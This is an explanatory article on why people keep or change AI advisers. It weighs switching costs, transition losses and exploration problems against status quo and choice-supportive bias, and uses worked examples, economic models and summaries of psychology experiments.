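# Switching costs and reluctance to change AI advisers in human-AI teams

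## What changing an AI adviser involves

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends an answer or an action while a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may use one that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and an office worker may ask a general-purpose chatbot questions. The person and the adviser form a human-AI team, which is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on a shared task. Better advisers appear frequently, yet people who have worked with one for a long time can be slow to leave it. This reluctance is partly sensible, because changing takes time and money and temporarily lowers performance, but it may also be partly bias. Economists have studied switching costs seriously since the 1980s, and psychologists have studied the biases for about as long, but few studies have observed people changing AI advisers. Most of the evidence comes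 from related questions, such as how people choose investments or how many chatbots they use.

In an invented example, an analyst at a wholesale company has spent a year using an AI adviser that predicts which incoming orders will arrive on time, and she decides whether to buy backup stock. The adviser is right about 900 of every 1,000 orders, and all 100 mistakes concern overseas suppliers. She has noticed this, so she phones the overseas suppliers herself, catches the mistakes, and accepts the predictions for domestic orders without checking them. Then a new adviser becomes available that is right about 940 orders, with 20 mistakes on overseas orders and 40 on domestic ones. If she switches and keeps her old routine, she catches the 20 overseas mistakes but misses the 40 domestic ones. Although the new adviser is four percentage points more accurate, her own errors rise from zero to 40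 per 1,000 orders and stay there until she learns where it fails. A temporary fall in team performance after a change of adviser or partner is called a transition loss.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a hospital. A doctor has used a system that predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy for a year, and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor does not know this. The doctor and the analyst have each built a mental model, a set of beliefs about when the system is right and when it fails. Building one requires outcome feedback, which means learning after a decision whether the advice was correct. Some jobs provide much more of this feedback than others. People find out within days whether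 a delivery has arrived, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a loan goes bad, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Five decisions

Studies of AI use often treat several decisions as one, though the analyst would make them separately. Reliance is following an adviser's recommendation on a particular decision. Retention is continuing to use the same adviser when another is available. The analyst keeps her adviser even though she ignores it on overseas orders, and a colleague might follow every recommendation from an adviser he would readily replace. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the other. Bansal and colleagues describe this kind of work as a four-step cycle in which a case arrives, the AI system suggests an action, the person decides, and a reward follows. The cycle does not include choosing the adviser.

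When a user accepts an updated version of an adviser, the name, subscription and saved history stay the same, but the pattern of errors changes. Bansal and colleagues score an update's backward compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the analyst's new adviser were an update of the old one, it would score 860 out of 900, or about 96%. The 40 orders that only the update gets wrong cause all of the damage, because she no longer checks them. To account for this, a second definition in the same paper counts only the cases where a given user trusted the old system and it was right. Developers with many users can rarely apply it, since they would have to track each person's mental model.

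Moving to another supplier changes the error pattern, the interface, the contract and the stored history all at once. Users can still keep the old supplier, and many practise multi-homing, which means using several competing AI services over the same period. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 active users of AI chat assistants, who averaged 2.83 platforms each. Only 17.6% used a single platform. The paper takes this as a sign of low switching costs, but that inference is shaky because opening a second account leaves the first one intact. The number of accounts a person holds mostly reflects how easy it is to add an adviser, and is weak evidence of how hard it is to give one up. Trying a service also doesn't mean depending on it. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and found that four in five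 had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% deliberately sent different tasks to different assistants.

The analyst can also go back to working without an adviser and telephone everybody. Studies that offer only an old adviser and a new one cannot distinguish people who prefer the old adviser from people who would rather have none.

### What a change costs

A switching cost is anything a person loses by changing advisers but would not lose by staying. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), an economics survey, describes it as an investment specific to the current seller that the buyer must duplicate for a new one. The investment in an AI adviser takes at least five forms.

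The financial cost of switching is the easiest to measure. An AI model has to process the whole conversation again with each new message, but a provider charges much less for this if it already holds the conversation in a cache, a temporary store. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the charges for identical histories sent to an old provider that had them cached and a new provider that did not. The new provider charged about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) and about 26 times as much for one of 200,000. With no cache on either side, the new provider was roughly 45% cheaper. A customer who switches therefore loses the cache discount, but only once, because the new provider caches the history after the first message. This cost falls on firms and developers who pay by the token,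 not on people with a flat monthly plan.

Set-up time covers connecting the new system to company files, getting security approval and rewriting saved instructions. *The Challenger* (2025), a paper on when to replace a machine-learning model already in use, separates the cost of testing a new model, the one-off cost of switching to it, and the cost of running it afterwards. A company that tests a new adviser and then rejects it has still paid for the test, so testing is a cost of gathering information, not of switching. Farrell and Klemperer similarly distinguish switching costs from search costs, but for most of their analysis they assume that buyers already know how good every product is, which is seldom true of buyers of AI advisers.

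Stored data can also discourage switching, because saved preferences, past conversations and uploaded files build up with one provider. In the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one man stuck with Google's Gemini for his hobbies because teaching another model about him would take too much effort: "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds". When he needed reliable information, he moved between platforms to cross-check facts, so his reluctance to switch was limited to the use where his stored history mattered.

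The analyst's 40 missed orders came from having to relearn where the system fails. Farrell and Klemperer note that pure learning costs arise only once. A buyer who has learned to use two products can switch between them with no further learning cost, whereas a transactional cost, such as returning rented equipment, recurs with every switch. This fits AI advisers less well than most products, because a provider may update the old adviser while the user is away, leaving her knowledge of it out of date. Updates also affect people who never switch. If the old adviser was about to change anyway, the user would have had to do some of the relearning even if she had stayed, and that part is not a switching cost.

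Emotional loss comes last and is the hardest to assess. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that once a system holds intimate disclosures and records of how a person copes, leaving it has a psychological cost as well as a practical one. The argument is theoretical and doesn't rest on measurements of people leaving, but the protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o suggest that the loss is real for some users. An analyst who uses an AI adviser to study delivery times probably feels very little of it. Economists include psychological costs among switching costs, but people are also known to shift their preferences towards products they have already chosen or received. A sense of loss that comes from such a shift could be classed as a cost or as a bias, and that choice affects how reasonable it seems to stay.

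### Why staying does not show bias

Suppose the analyst turns the new adviser down. There are four explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

She may have judged that the switching costs exceed the benefit, which depends on how much better the new adviser is and how long she expects to use it. Or the old adviser may suit her work better. The figures of 900 and 940 are averages over all orders. For a colleague who handles only domestic suppliers, the old adviser makes no mistakes and the new one makes 40, so he would be right to keep the old one even if there were no switching costs.

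She also may not know how good the new adviser is. The figure of 940 came from a salesman and may describe some other company's orders. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, point out that a consumer who can judge a brand only by using it may reasonably stay with one that has proved reliable. They add that because analysis takes effort, it can be sensible to compare the options carefully once and not again unless circumstances change a good deal.

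The remaining explanation is a bias, but the related terms mean different things. Status quo bias is favouring an option more than its merits justify because it is the current one. Choice-supportive bias is remembering or judging the option one chose as better than it was, and the rejected options as worse. In *Misremembrance of options past*, participants credited more good features to the option they had picked than to its competitor, sometimes wrongly. Choice inertia is repeating the previous choice, whatever the cause, so the term describes behaviour without explaining it. *Inertia and Decision Making* (Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li, 2016) studies a narrower tendency called decision inertia, which is repeating a choice regardless of how it turned out.

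Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Users with this bias accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The bias is a form of reliance, and by itself it does not favor the old adviser over the new one, because an uncritical user would be just as uncritical of either. It could still indirectly lead users to keep a poor adviser longer, because a user who never checks has little chance of discovering that the adviser is poor.

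### What a study must hold constant

Samuelson and Zeckhauser show how to isolate a preference for the current option. In one version of a question, people imagine that they have inherited a sum of money and must choose among several investments. In another version, given to different people, the choices are the same, but much of the inheritance is already in one of the investments, and the question states that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant. Since the options, the information and the cost of moving all match, if more people choose an investment when the money is already in it, this suggests that they favor it because it is the current option. However, Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede that in a couple of their questions, people may instead have made a fairly sensible inference about quality, assuming that somebody had picked the existing option for a good reason.

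A test with AI advisers would need the same controls and some extra ones. Participants would have to know how accurate both advisers are on the cases in front of them, not just on average. Price and set-up would have to match, and stored data would have to carry over. Participants would also need equal practice with both, because otherwise having to relearn would be a real reason not to switch. This condition is awkward because long use is what makes an adviser the incumbent. Researchers can give people plenty of practice with both and then name one at random as the current adviser, or they can give no practice with either, which removes the year of shared work that made the question interesting. Varying whether participants choose their first adviser or are assigned one would help separate choice-supportive bias from status quo bias. Participants should be free to work unaided throughout,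 and researchers should record retention separately from reliance.

Nobody can arrange all this outside the laboratory, but patterns of switching can still help to show why people stay with an adviser. Farrell and Klemperer describe a method that Moshkin and Shachar (2000) applied to television viewing. A viewer held back by search costs does not know what else is on, so he reacts only to how well the present channel suits him, while a viewer held back by switching costs reacts to what every channel is showing. On that test, 72% of viewers behaved as if they had switching costs and 28% as if they had search costs. Similar data on AI advisers could help to separate ignorance of the alternatives from the cost of moving. They would be less useful for identifying bias, because a steady preference for the current option looks just like a switching cost in such data. For AI assistants, Zou's survey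 does not resolve how much of people's switching depends on task fit and how much on habit.

### Who chooses the adviser

In many workplaces, the analyst would not make this choice alone. In Zou's survey, 79% of people with paid ChatGPT plans pay for them themselves, compared with 28% of those with paid Microsoft Copilot plans, which an employer or school usually provides. Paying for a plan is not quite the same as choosing it, but an employee's two years of using Copilot may reflect only the length of her company's contract. The company and the employee also have different incentives, since the company pays for the licence and the employee does the relearning after a switch.

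The biases to expect also depend on who chose the adviser. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, reviewed experiments on memory for past choices and found that people generally misremember in favour of options they chose freely. When somebody else assigned the option, the effect appeared only if people believed the assignment was in their best interest. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues likewise found decision inertia more clearly after free choices than after required ones. None of these experiments involved AI advisers. If the results carry over, an analyst who picked her own adviser should be more inclined to remember it too favourably than one whose IT department assigned it, unless the second analyst believes the department acted in her best interest. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even when the question itself specified the current option,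 so that bias does not require people to have chosen the option themselves.

Sometimes the provider decides to change the adviser. The developer of the readmission system installed the 98% version without the doctor's agreement. When a provider withdraws a model, the user can only take the replacement, go to another supplier or work unaided.

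## Theory: when keeping an adviser is rational

When users have a choice, changing advisers is worthwhile if the gain per decision, multiplied by the number of decisions left, exceeds the set-up cost plus the transition loss. The gain is the accuracy the team will eventually reach with the new adviser minus its current accuracy. The decisions left are those the team will make before it changes advisers again or the task ends.

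Suppose a team makes 20 decisions a day and gets 16 of them (80%) right with its old adviser. With a new adviser, it will eventually get 17 a day right (85%). Setting up the new system takes staff time worth 15 correct decisions. For the first 10 days, while people learn where the new adviser fails, the team gets only 15 a day right (75%).

| End of day | Correct decisions if the team stays | Correct decisions if it changes, minus set-up |
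|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 135 |
| 30 | 480 | 475 |
| 35 | 560 | 560 |
| 60 | 960 | 985 |

The team breaks even on day 35. The rule gives the same answer as long as the transition loss is the shortfall from the 85% that the team reaches later. That shortfall is 10 percentage points over 200 decisions, or 20 correct decisions, and set-up brings the total loss to 35. The new adviser adds one correct decision a day, so the team needs 35 days to recover the loss. Measuring the transition loss against the old 80%, while still counting the gain from day one, would wrongly put break-even at day 25.

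If another model replaces the new adviser after 30 days, the team will have made five fewer correct decisions than if it had kept the original. It may do better to skip a version. Suppose the next model raises accuracy to 90%, with the same set-up cost and the same 10 days at 75%. A team still using the original adviser would break even on day 23, but a team that had already moved to the 85% adviser would need until day 45. Frequent releases are therefore a good reason to skip some versions, but not all.

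The time to break even depends heavily on whether learning a new adviser takes a set number of days or a set number of decisions. If the 10 bad days represent 200 decisions of practice, the break-even point is 700 decisions, however long those take. A team that makes 200 decisions a day reaches it in three and a half days, while a person who makes two a day needs almost a year. Heavy users then have the most reason to change, even though they have probably learned the most about the old adviser. These figures are invented, and later experiments on teams that changed partners give a better idea of real transition losses.

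Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, prove a version of the rule for someone who values the future less than the present. The current option pays a₁ each period, the alternative pays a₂, moving costs c, and each period counts ρ times as much as the one before it, with ρ below 1. Moving is best if

a₂ − c(1 − ρ) > a₁

or, put differently, if the gain per period times 1/(1 − ρ) exceeds the cost. The factor 1/(1 − ρ) takes the place of the number of periods left. It can also represent uncertainty about how long the new adviser will last. If 1 − ρ is the daily chance that the new adviser becomes obsolete, and the team pays the whole cost of 35 up front, it should change when that chance is below one in 35.

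Switching costs make the option already in use worth more than an otherwise identical alternative. A user who prefers her current adviser to an identical one isn't showing status quo bias if switching would take any time, effort or money.

Banks and Sundaram's main result is that when people choose among options of uncertain quality and face switching costs, no method that scores each option on its own characteristics and always picks the highest score is optimal in general. Such a method is optimal without switching costs. With them, the value of staying also depends on how likely the person is to want to come back and how hard coming back would be. Trying a new adviser is therefore easier to justify if the user can easily return to the old one, for example by keeping the old account open.

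### How much evidence a comparison takes

The team in the example knew in advance that it would reach 85%. A real team has to find out, and small differences in accuracy are hard to detect. The standard calculation for two independent samples gives the number of scored decisions needed with each adviser:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. At 20 decisions a day, 900 decisions take 45 days with each adviser, which is longer than the new adviser needs to make up for the losses from switching. The number of decisions needed grows quickly as the gap in accuracy shrinks, from about 200 per adviser to tell 80% from 90% to about 25,000 to tell 80% from 81%.

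Other ways to compare the advisers need fewer cases. If long experience has already established that the old adviser gives 80% accuracy, the team needs only about 470 scored decisions with the new one. The team could also run both advisers on the same cases. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of cases, about 310 cases are enough. However, this second method tests the advisers alone, and the team needs to know how accurate its people will be when they work with each one.

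Changing advisers can be rational with fewer than 900 scored decisions, because a 5% significance level is a research convention and a user only has to make the better bet. After 100 decisions with each adviser, the better one will be ahead about four times in five. Suppose the team thinks the new adviser either gives the full five-point gain or is only as good as the old one. With 60 days of work left, changing gains 25 correct decisions in the good case and loses 25 in the bad case, so the team should change if it thinks the good case is more likely than not. With a year left, changing gains 330 in the good case and still loses only 25 in the bad case, so the team should change if it thinks the good case has a probability above about 7%. Uncertainty about quality is therefore a good reason to stay for a short job but a much weaker one for a long job, unless the new adviser might well be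 worse.

All of these calculations assume that the user gets outcome feedback. Without it, the user cannot score either adviser, a problem examined in the experiments on noticing a poor adviser.

### The exploration problem

Even with perfect feedback, a user learns little about an adviser she doesn't use. Trying it might lead to worse decisions today but gives her information that helps later. Researchers call this the exploration problem and usually study it with "bandits", simplified gambling problems where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

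*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes a classic way to get stuck with the worse of two options. A player tries each option once and afterwards always picks the one with the better average. If the better option fails on its one trial and the worse option succeeds, the player never returns to the better one, because its average stays at zero and the other's always stays above zero. With advisers that are right 80% and 85% of the time, this would happen to 12% of users, even with no switching cost or bias toward the current adviser.

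That player is naive, but Banihashem and colleagues show that more careful behavior doesn't remove the problem. In their model, a series of users each make a few decisions, seeing the results of everyone before them and planning optimally for only their own decisions. Although each user may explore a little for her own benefit, there is always some chance that the users collectively abandon the better of two options for good. Banihashem and colleagues give repeated use of an AI system as one application and suggest that one person's separate bursts of work can be treated like separate users. A person who plans only for this afternoon's task may never find it worthwhile to test another adviser, even if testing one would be worthwhile over a year. By contrast, they note that in related models where users live forever, each can eventually learn the best option alone.

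The result is purely mathematical, but an experiment shows a similar pattern in people. In *Metacognitive Bandits*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues asked participants to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, over 240 trials. After giving a first answer, participants could ask for a simulated AI system's advice. They always found out whether their final answer was right, but saw the system's answer only if they asked. Their first answers were right 69% of the time and the system was right 81% of the time, yet they asked less often as the experiment went on, and some stopped after a few trials. Kumar and colleagues broadly reproduced this pattern with a simulated decision-maker that makes near-optimal use of limited experience and incurs a small penalty for asking. The experiment measured whether people consulted an adviser, not whether they switched advisers, but it suggests that people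 who don't dislike AI can still neglect a good adviser because they stopped collecting evidence about it.

Users may also learn too little from a half-hearted trial. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (Scialla, Patriarca and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who start using a new technology alongside the old one only after encountering it enough times within a limited period. They then drop whichever technology they use too little. The new technology starts with 5% of users in every simulation. In one, people need 260 encounters to adopt it, and it takes over quickly. In another, they need 650, and the old technology keeps almost all of the use for more than two years, if each step is a day, before it suddenly collapses. In a third, a few people try the new technology but it never catches on. The simulations contain no data on AI advisers, but they illustrate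 why a stable market share is poor evidence of what individual users are doing. Some may never have tried the alternative, and others may have tried it and gone back.

### A model of inertia

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, describe in more detail how a person can stay with a choice after it has become the worse one. Their model covers an operator who switches between automatic and manual control of a plant, not between two AI advisers.

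The operator has a belief, B, about how capable the automation is. If she can observe its true capability, C, her belief moves part of the way toward it at each step:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

The number b₁ is larger when the display is less informative. At b₁ = 1 her belief jumps straight to the truth, and at b₁ = 10 it closes only a tenth of the gap each time. If she can't observe the automation, her belief drifts back toward whatever she thought at the start:

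B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀) × [B(initial) − B(n−1)]

She has a similar belief about her own skill at manual control. Trust, T, follows the belief about the automation (B_A), and self-confidence, SC, follows the belief about manual control (B_M):

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B_A(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s) × SC(n−1) + s × B_M(n) + ε(n)

Here s is the weight on the latest belief, between 0 and 1, and ε is random variation. Her preference for automation is the difference between the two:

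P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

An operator using the automation switches to manual control only when P falls below −θ, and returns to automation only when P rises above θ. Between those thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

Gao and Lee set s at 0.5 and θ at 0.27. They set b₁ at 2 for operators who heard sounds that tracked the state of the plant, and at 10 for operators who heard meaningless noise. Suppose an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.7, her trust starts at 0.9, and the automation's capability suddenly drops from 0.9 to 0.3. Ignoring random variation, she takes over on the fourth step with the informative sounds and on the sixteenth with the noise. If capability drops only to 0.5, she never takes over, although manual control is now clearly better, because her preference settles at −0.2, short of the −0.27 threshold.

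The model produces inertia in three ways: beliefs lag behind the facts, trust lags behind beliefs, and the threshold blocks any change when the difference is small. Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant while faults appeared in either the automatic or the manual controls. It accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much people used the automation. This is a fairly weak test because the researchers chose the parameters partly to fit the same data.

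Their checks on individual parameters are more informative. In the condition where the model fitted best, removing the lag between belief and trust (s = 1) lowered the fit only from 79% to 77%. Removing the threshold lowered it to 6%, because simulated operators then kept switching back and forth within a trial, while real ones mostly stayed in one mode. The threshold therefore explains much more of the persistence in participants' behavior than slow-moving trust does, although their trust ratings did lag behind the faults.

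The model also contains a form of the exploration problem, because operators can sometimes learn how automation performs only by using it. Air traffic controllers can watch a radar's performance even when they don't act on it, but someone who sorts papers by hand learns nothing about the photocopier's automatic sorter. Gao and Lee simulated both kinds of automation recovering from a fault, and the simulated operators returned sooner to the kind they could observe while in manual control. A user who has left an AI adviser usually can't observe its performance unless she runs it alongside the new one.

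Extending the model to two AI advisers would mean replacing self-confidence with trust in the second adviser, which Gao and Lee did not test. The model also does not show whether a threshold is reasonable. Under the break-even rule, the threshold depends on how much work is left. With the costs in the earlier example, the new adviser must be just over six percentage points better to justify a change for 30 days' work, but only about a third of a point better for a year's. Gao and Lee's θ is the same in both cases. An experiment could separate sensible caution from bias by telling some participants that they have many decisions left and others that they have few. If those with many decisions left demand as large an improvement as those with few before they change, switching costs do not fully explain their reluctance.

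### How suppliers gain from switching costs

Economists also consider how suppliers set prices when switching is costly. In the simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods and cannot promise future prices. Suppose each firm spends $20 a year to serve the customer, and changing supplier in the second year would cost the customer $15. The current supplier can then charge almost $35 in the second year, because switching to a rival that charges $20 would cost the customer $35 in total. Both firms know this, so they cut the first-year price to $5 to win the customer. The customer pays $40 over the two years, the same as she would without a switching cost.

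In this model, a high price for existing customers does not mean they made a mistake, because they received the money in advance as a discount. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, writes that the outcome is seldom this good. In most models, switching costs raise suppliers' profits and leave society worse off. Suppliers focus on charging their own customers and compete less for each other's, and buyers who expect to be locked in respond less to today's price. Arie and Grieco, in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, describe another short-term effect that can lower prices. Klemperer also concedes that there is little convincing evidence from outside the laboratory.

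A supplier that must charge everyone the same price has to choose between a high price, which earns more from customers who are unlikely to leave, and a low price, which attracts new ones. Firms with many existing customers tend to choose the high price, which makes it easier for new suppliers to win people who have not yet chosen one. Suppliers of AI advisers could therefore compete intensely for first-time users even while long-standing users rarely switch.

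Suppliers can also create switching costs on purpose. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. A deliberately created cost belongs in the customer's break-even calculation like any other. Staying may be rational for her even if the barrier serves no useful purpose, so users' rational decisions to stay do not show that the market is working well. The best time to consider switching costs is therefore before choosing the first adviser.

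These costs are hard to measure. Farrell and Klemperer cite Shum's analysis of breakfast cereal purchases, which put the average cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Changing cereals requires no retraining, so the estimate probably includes habit and some lasting differences in taste.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to companies that build products on another company's AI model. With use, these companies learn to adapt the model more cheaply, but some of that knowledge is useless with a rival's model. The supplier's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is. When it is weak, the supplier charges a high fee, shares technical information freely, and lets the customer leave later. When learning is stronger, the supplier keeps the fee high but shares less, because shared information would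 also help the customer adapt to a rival. When it is very strong, the supplier cuts the fee so that the customer gains enough experience to stay, and can then share more. Suppliers find it harder to keep customers whose experience carries over to other models. Similarly, an analyst who learns general ways to check any AI adviser can switch more easily than one who has learned only the quirks of her current adviser.

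Falling prices do not necessarily make it easier to change suppliers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that as the price of processing text falls, suppliers can profit from stored data and from their own formats for connecting models to other software. Shared technical standards remove only part of that barrier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) looks for the effect of switching costs in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many suppliers' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which customers cannot download, handled about 80% of the text there. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. But changing models on OpenRouter is comparatively easy, so switching costs should matter less there than almost anywhere else. Many customers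 may have chosen closed models because they thought the extra performance was worth the money.

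## Psychology experiments on status quo and choice-supportive bias

Market data like OpenRouter's cannot separate bias from a sensible preference, because nobody controls what customers know or their switching costs. Psychologists can control both, but the main experiments on status quo bias and choice-supportive bias asked people to choose among investments, jobs, cars and gambles, and none measured whether people changed AI advisers.

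### The size of status quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. Each student saw only one version of each question. One question asked students to choose among four investments for an inheritance. When the inheritance was simply a sum of money, 32% chose municipal bonds. When much of it was already in municipal bonds, 47% left it there. When much of it was in one of the other investments, only 21% moved it to municipal bonds.

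Samuelson and Zeckhauser then pooled the questions of this kind. If N is the share of people who choose an option when none of the options is the current one, their results fit two equations:

Share choosing an option that is current = 0.17 + 0.83 × N

Share choosing an option when another is current = 0.83 × N

If two options are equally popular, making one of them the status quo raises its share from 50% to about 59%. With four equally popular options, the share rises from 25% to about 38%. Unpopular options gain the most. An option that 10% of people would otherwise choose gains about 15 percentage points, while one that 90% would choose gains about two. If AI advisers followed the same pattern, a quarter of existing users could stay with an outdated adviser that only one new user in ten would pick, even with no switching costs.

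Another question measured the bias in rent. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, better located one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Those in the older building would pay extra rent to move to the newer one, on average about 10% of the newer building's rent. Those already in the newer building wanted a rent cut of about 22% to leave it. The difference between the buildings was therefore worth about twice as much to students who stood to lose it.

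In these questions, the researchers set the status quo. In a separate test, students set their own by choosing how large a fleet an airline should lease, first for one year and then for the next. They could change the fleet between years at no cost. When the second-year forecast was bad, 57% of students who had first chosen under a good forecast picked the large fleet, compared with 43% of students who saw the bad forecast in the first year. The students' position resembles that of someone who picks an AI adviser and then finds that conditions have changed, but the comparison involved only 51 students, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

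The students received no money for their answers, and the decisions were imaginary. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that the bias should be stronger in real life, where people may have lived with a choice for some time and others may know about it. People may also not notice that they have a decision to make, whereas in the experiments the alternatives were always printed on the page.

### What the replication found

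In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with Americans online. In the first experiment, 311 people answered questions about a highway safety budget and the color of a new car. A year later, another 316 answered the same two questions plus two more, about the inherited investments and a choice of college teaching jobs. Participants had to show that they understood each question, including which option was current, before they could answer.

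The researchers compared the odds of choosing an option when it was the current one with the odds when another option was. Being current made the odds for each budget option at least 2.5 times as high in the first experiment and at least 2.8 times as high in the second. The odds were 1.8 to 4.9 times as high across the job options and 1.7 to 3.2 times as high across the investments. These estimates are useful because the original study was too small to measure the effect well. Xiao and colleagues estimate that its tests had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it reported.

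The car question did not replicate well. In the first experiment, making a color the current choice had no reliable effect for any of the four colors. In the second, it made two of them more popular, while silver was slightly less popular as the current color than as an alternative. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's original results were also mixed. They found a clear bias when they offered four colors, but when they offered only tan and white, both were less popular as the current color than as the alternative.

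Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car question differs from the others because a buyer can change the color just by asking the dealer and knows exactly what she will get. Somebody considering a new job may imagine moving house, losing friends and disliking the new workplace, even if the question mentions none of this. If that is right, part of the measured bias is reasonable caution about switching costs that the researchers failed to rule out. The investment results fit this explanation, since that question stated that taxes and commissions were insignificant and it produced the weakest of the three effects found. The budget results fit it less well, because they showed the strongest effect even though the participants themselves would have lost nothing by changing the budget. Participants may have assumed that the agency had good reasons for its current split.

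Evidence from outside the laboratory has the same difficulty. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of car insurance in two American states. When Pennsylvania drivers could save money by giving up part of their right to sue, 75% kept the full right. In New Jersey, where drivers started with the limited right and could pay to extend it, only 20% did. In another survey, about 60% of households liked their present electricity service best, however reliable it was. Some households with frequent power cuts may have adapted to them, much as a user adapts to an adviser's known mistakes.

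Samuelson and Zeckhauser also cite a televised blind taste test in which about half of a panel of committed Budweiser drinkers preferred Schlitz. They take this as a sign that the drinkers' loyalty had little to do with taste. But about half would also pick Schlitz if nobody could tell the two beers apart, and then the drinkers would lose nothing by staying with Budweiser. A blind comparison of two AI advisers' answers would also need to check whether users were choosing at random, by asking them to judge the same pair of answers more than once.

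### Proposed causes

The best-known explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain. People see a new option's advantages over their current one as gains and its disadvantages as losses, so a new option that is only slightly better overall can look worse. For the analyst who predicts late deliveries, the new adviser makes 80 fewer mistakes than the old one on overseas orders but 40 more on domestic orders. If she counts each added mistake twice, roughly the ratio in the office question, the 40 added mistakes cancel out the 80 avoided. She would then see no reason to switch, even if she judged the advisers only by their own accuracy and ignored her routine of checking overseas orders.

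Regret could have a similar effect. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which people often regretted a bad outcome more when it followed from action than from inaction. An analyst who switches advisers and then misses a late delivery can blame the switch. If she stays and misses one, she may never learn that the other adviser would have caught it, so she has less to regret. If this explanation is right, people will switch more readily when someone else shares responsibility for the decision or when they can easily switch back.

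*The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences* (Ashby and Teodorescu, 2019) groups status quo bias with the sunk cost effect, in which people continue with a project because of what they have already put into it. For AI advisers, sunk costs are easy to confuse with switching costs. The year that the analyst spent learning her old adviser's habits is gone whether she stays or leaves, so it should not affect her decision. But what she learned in that year, such as where the adviser goes wrong, is still useful. She would lose much of that knowledge by leaving, so it should affect her decision and may be a good reason to stay.

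Comparing options can also be tiring and unpleasant, and keeping the current one avoids the work. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, tested this with 756 people and a chatbot. The chatbot first gave each person either a few yes-or-no questions or a harder task that required mental arithmetic and memory. It then presented the budget, investment or job question with two options. After the easy task, the results matched earlier studies for two of the three questions. The harder task moved the results toward a stronger bias in all three, but the bias was statistically significant in only one. With about 42 people in each group, the evidence that tired people favor the status quo more is suggestive at best. The participants also never decided whether to keep the chatbot itself.

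People may also prefer an existing option because they often assume that anything long established must be good, and because they come to like what they see frequently. They also like their beliefs and actions to agree, so they find reasons to approve of what they have already done. This last explanation applies best to people who made the original choice themselves, whereas loss aversion applies equally to people whose employer made it for them. Several causes probably operate at once, and Xiao and colleagues do not claim to have separated them.

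### When switching costs money

Ashby and Teodorescu deliberately added switching costs, which most of these experiments tried to remove. They asked 131 people online to choose repeatedly between two options, A and B, that paid points later converted into small sums of money. After each choice, participants saw only what their chosen option had paid. Each person made 50 choices for each of three pairs of options. In two of the pairs, one option paid more on average, by 6 or 12 points. Depending on their group, participants paid nothing, 10 points or 20 points each time they switched.

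In a second experiment, 253 people each chose 100 times between the same two options. After the 50th choice, the researchers swapped the options without telling the participants, so that the better one became the worse one.

The table shows what participants did over ten choices near the end of each block of 50. The results for the second experiment combine the blocks before and after the swap. The figures for the worse option and for mixed choices are approximate because they combine percentages from the paper.

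| Experiment | Cost per switch | Always chose the better option | Always chose the worse option | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options stay the same | 0 points | 58% | 0% | 42% |
| Options stay the same | 10 points | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Options stay the same | 20 points | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Options swap halfway | 0 points | 48% | 3% | 49% |
| Options swap halfway | 10 points | 61% | 25% | 14% |
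| Options swap halfway | 20 points | 63% | 26% | 11% |

Switching costs stopped some people from switching back and forth for no benefit, so more people stayed with the better option. But they also kept about a fifth to a quarter of people on the worse option, where almost nobody stayed when switching was free. Across all choices, people picked the better option less often when switching cost more.

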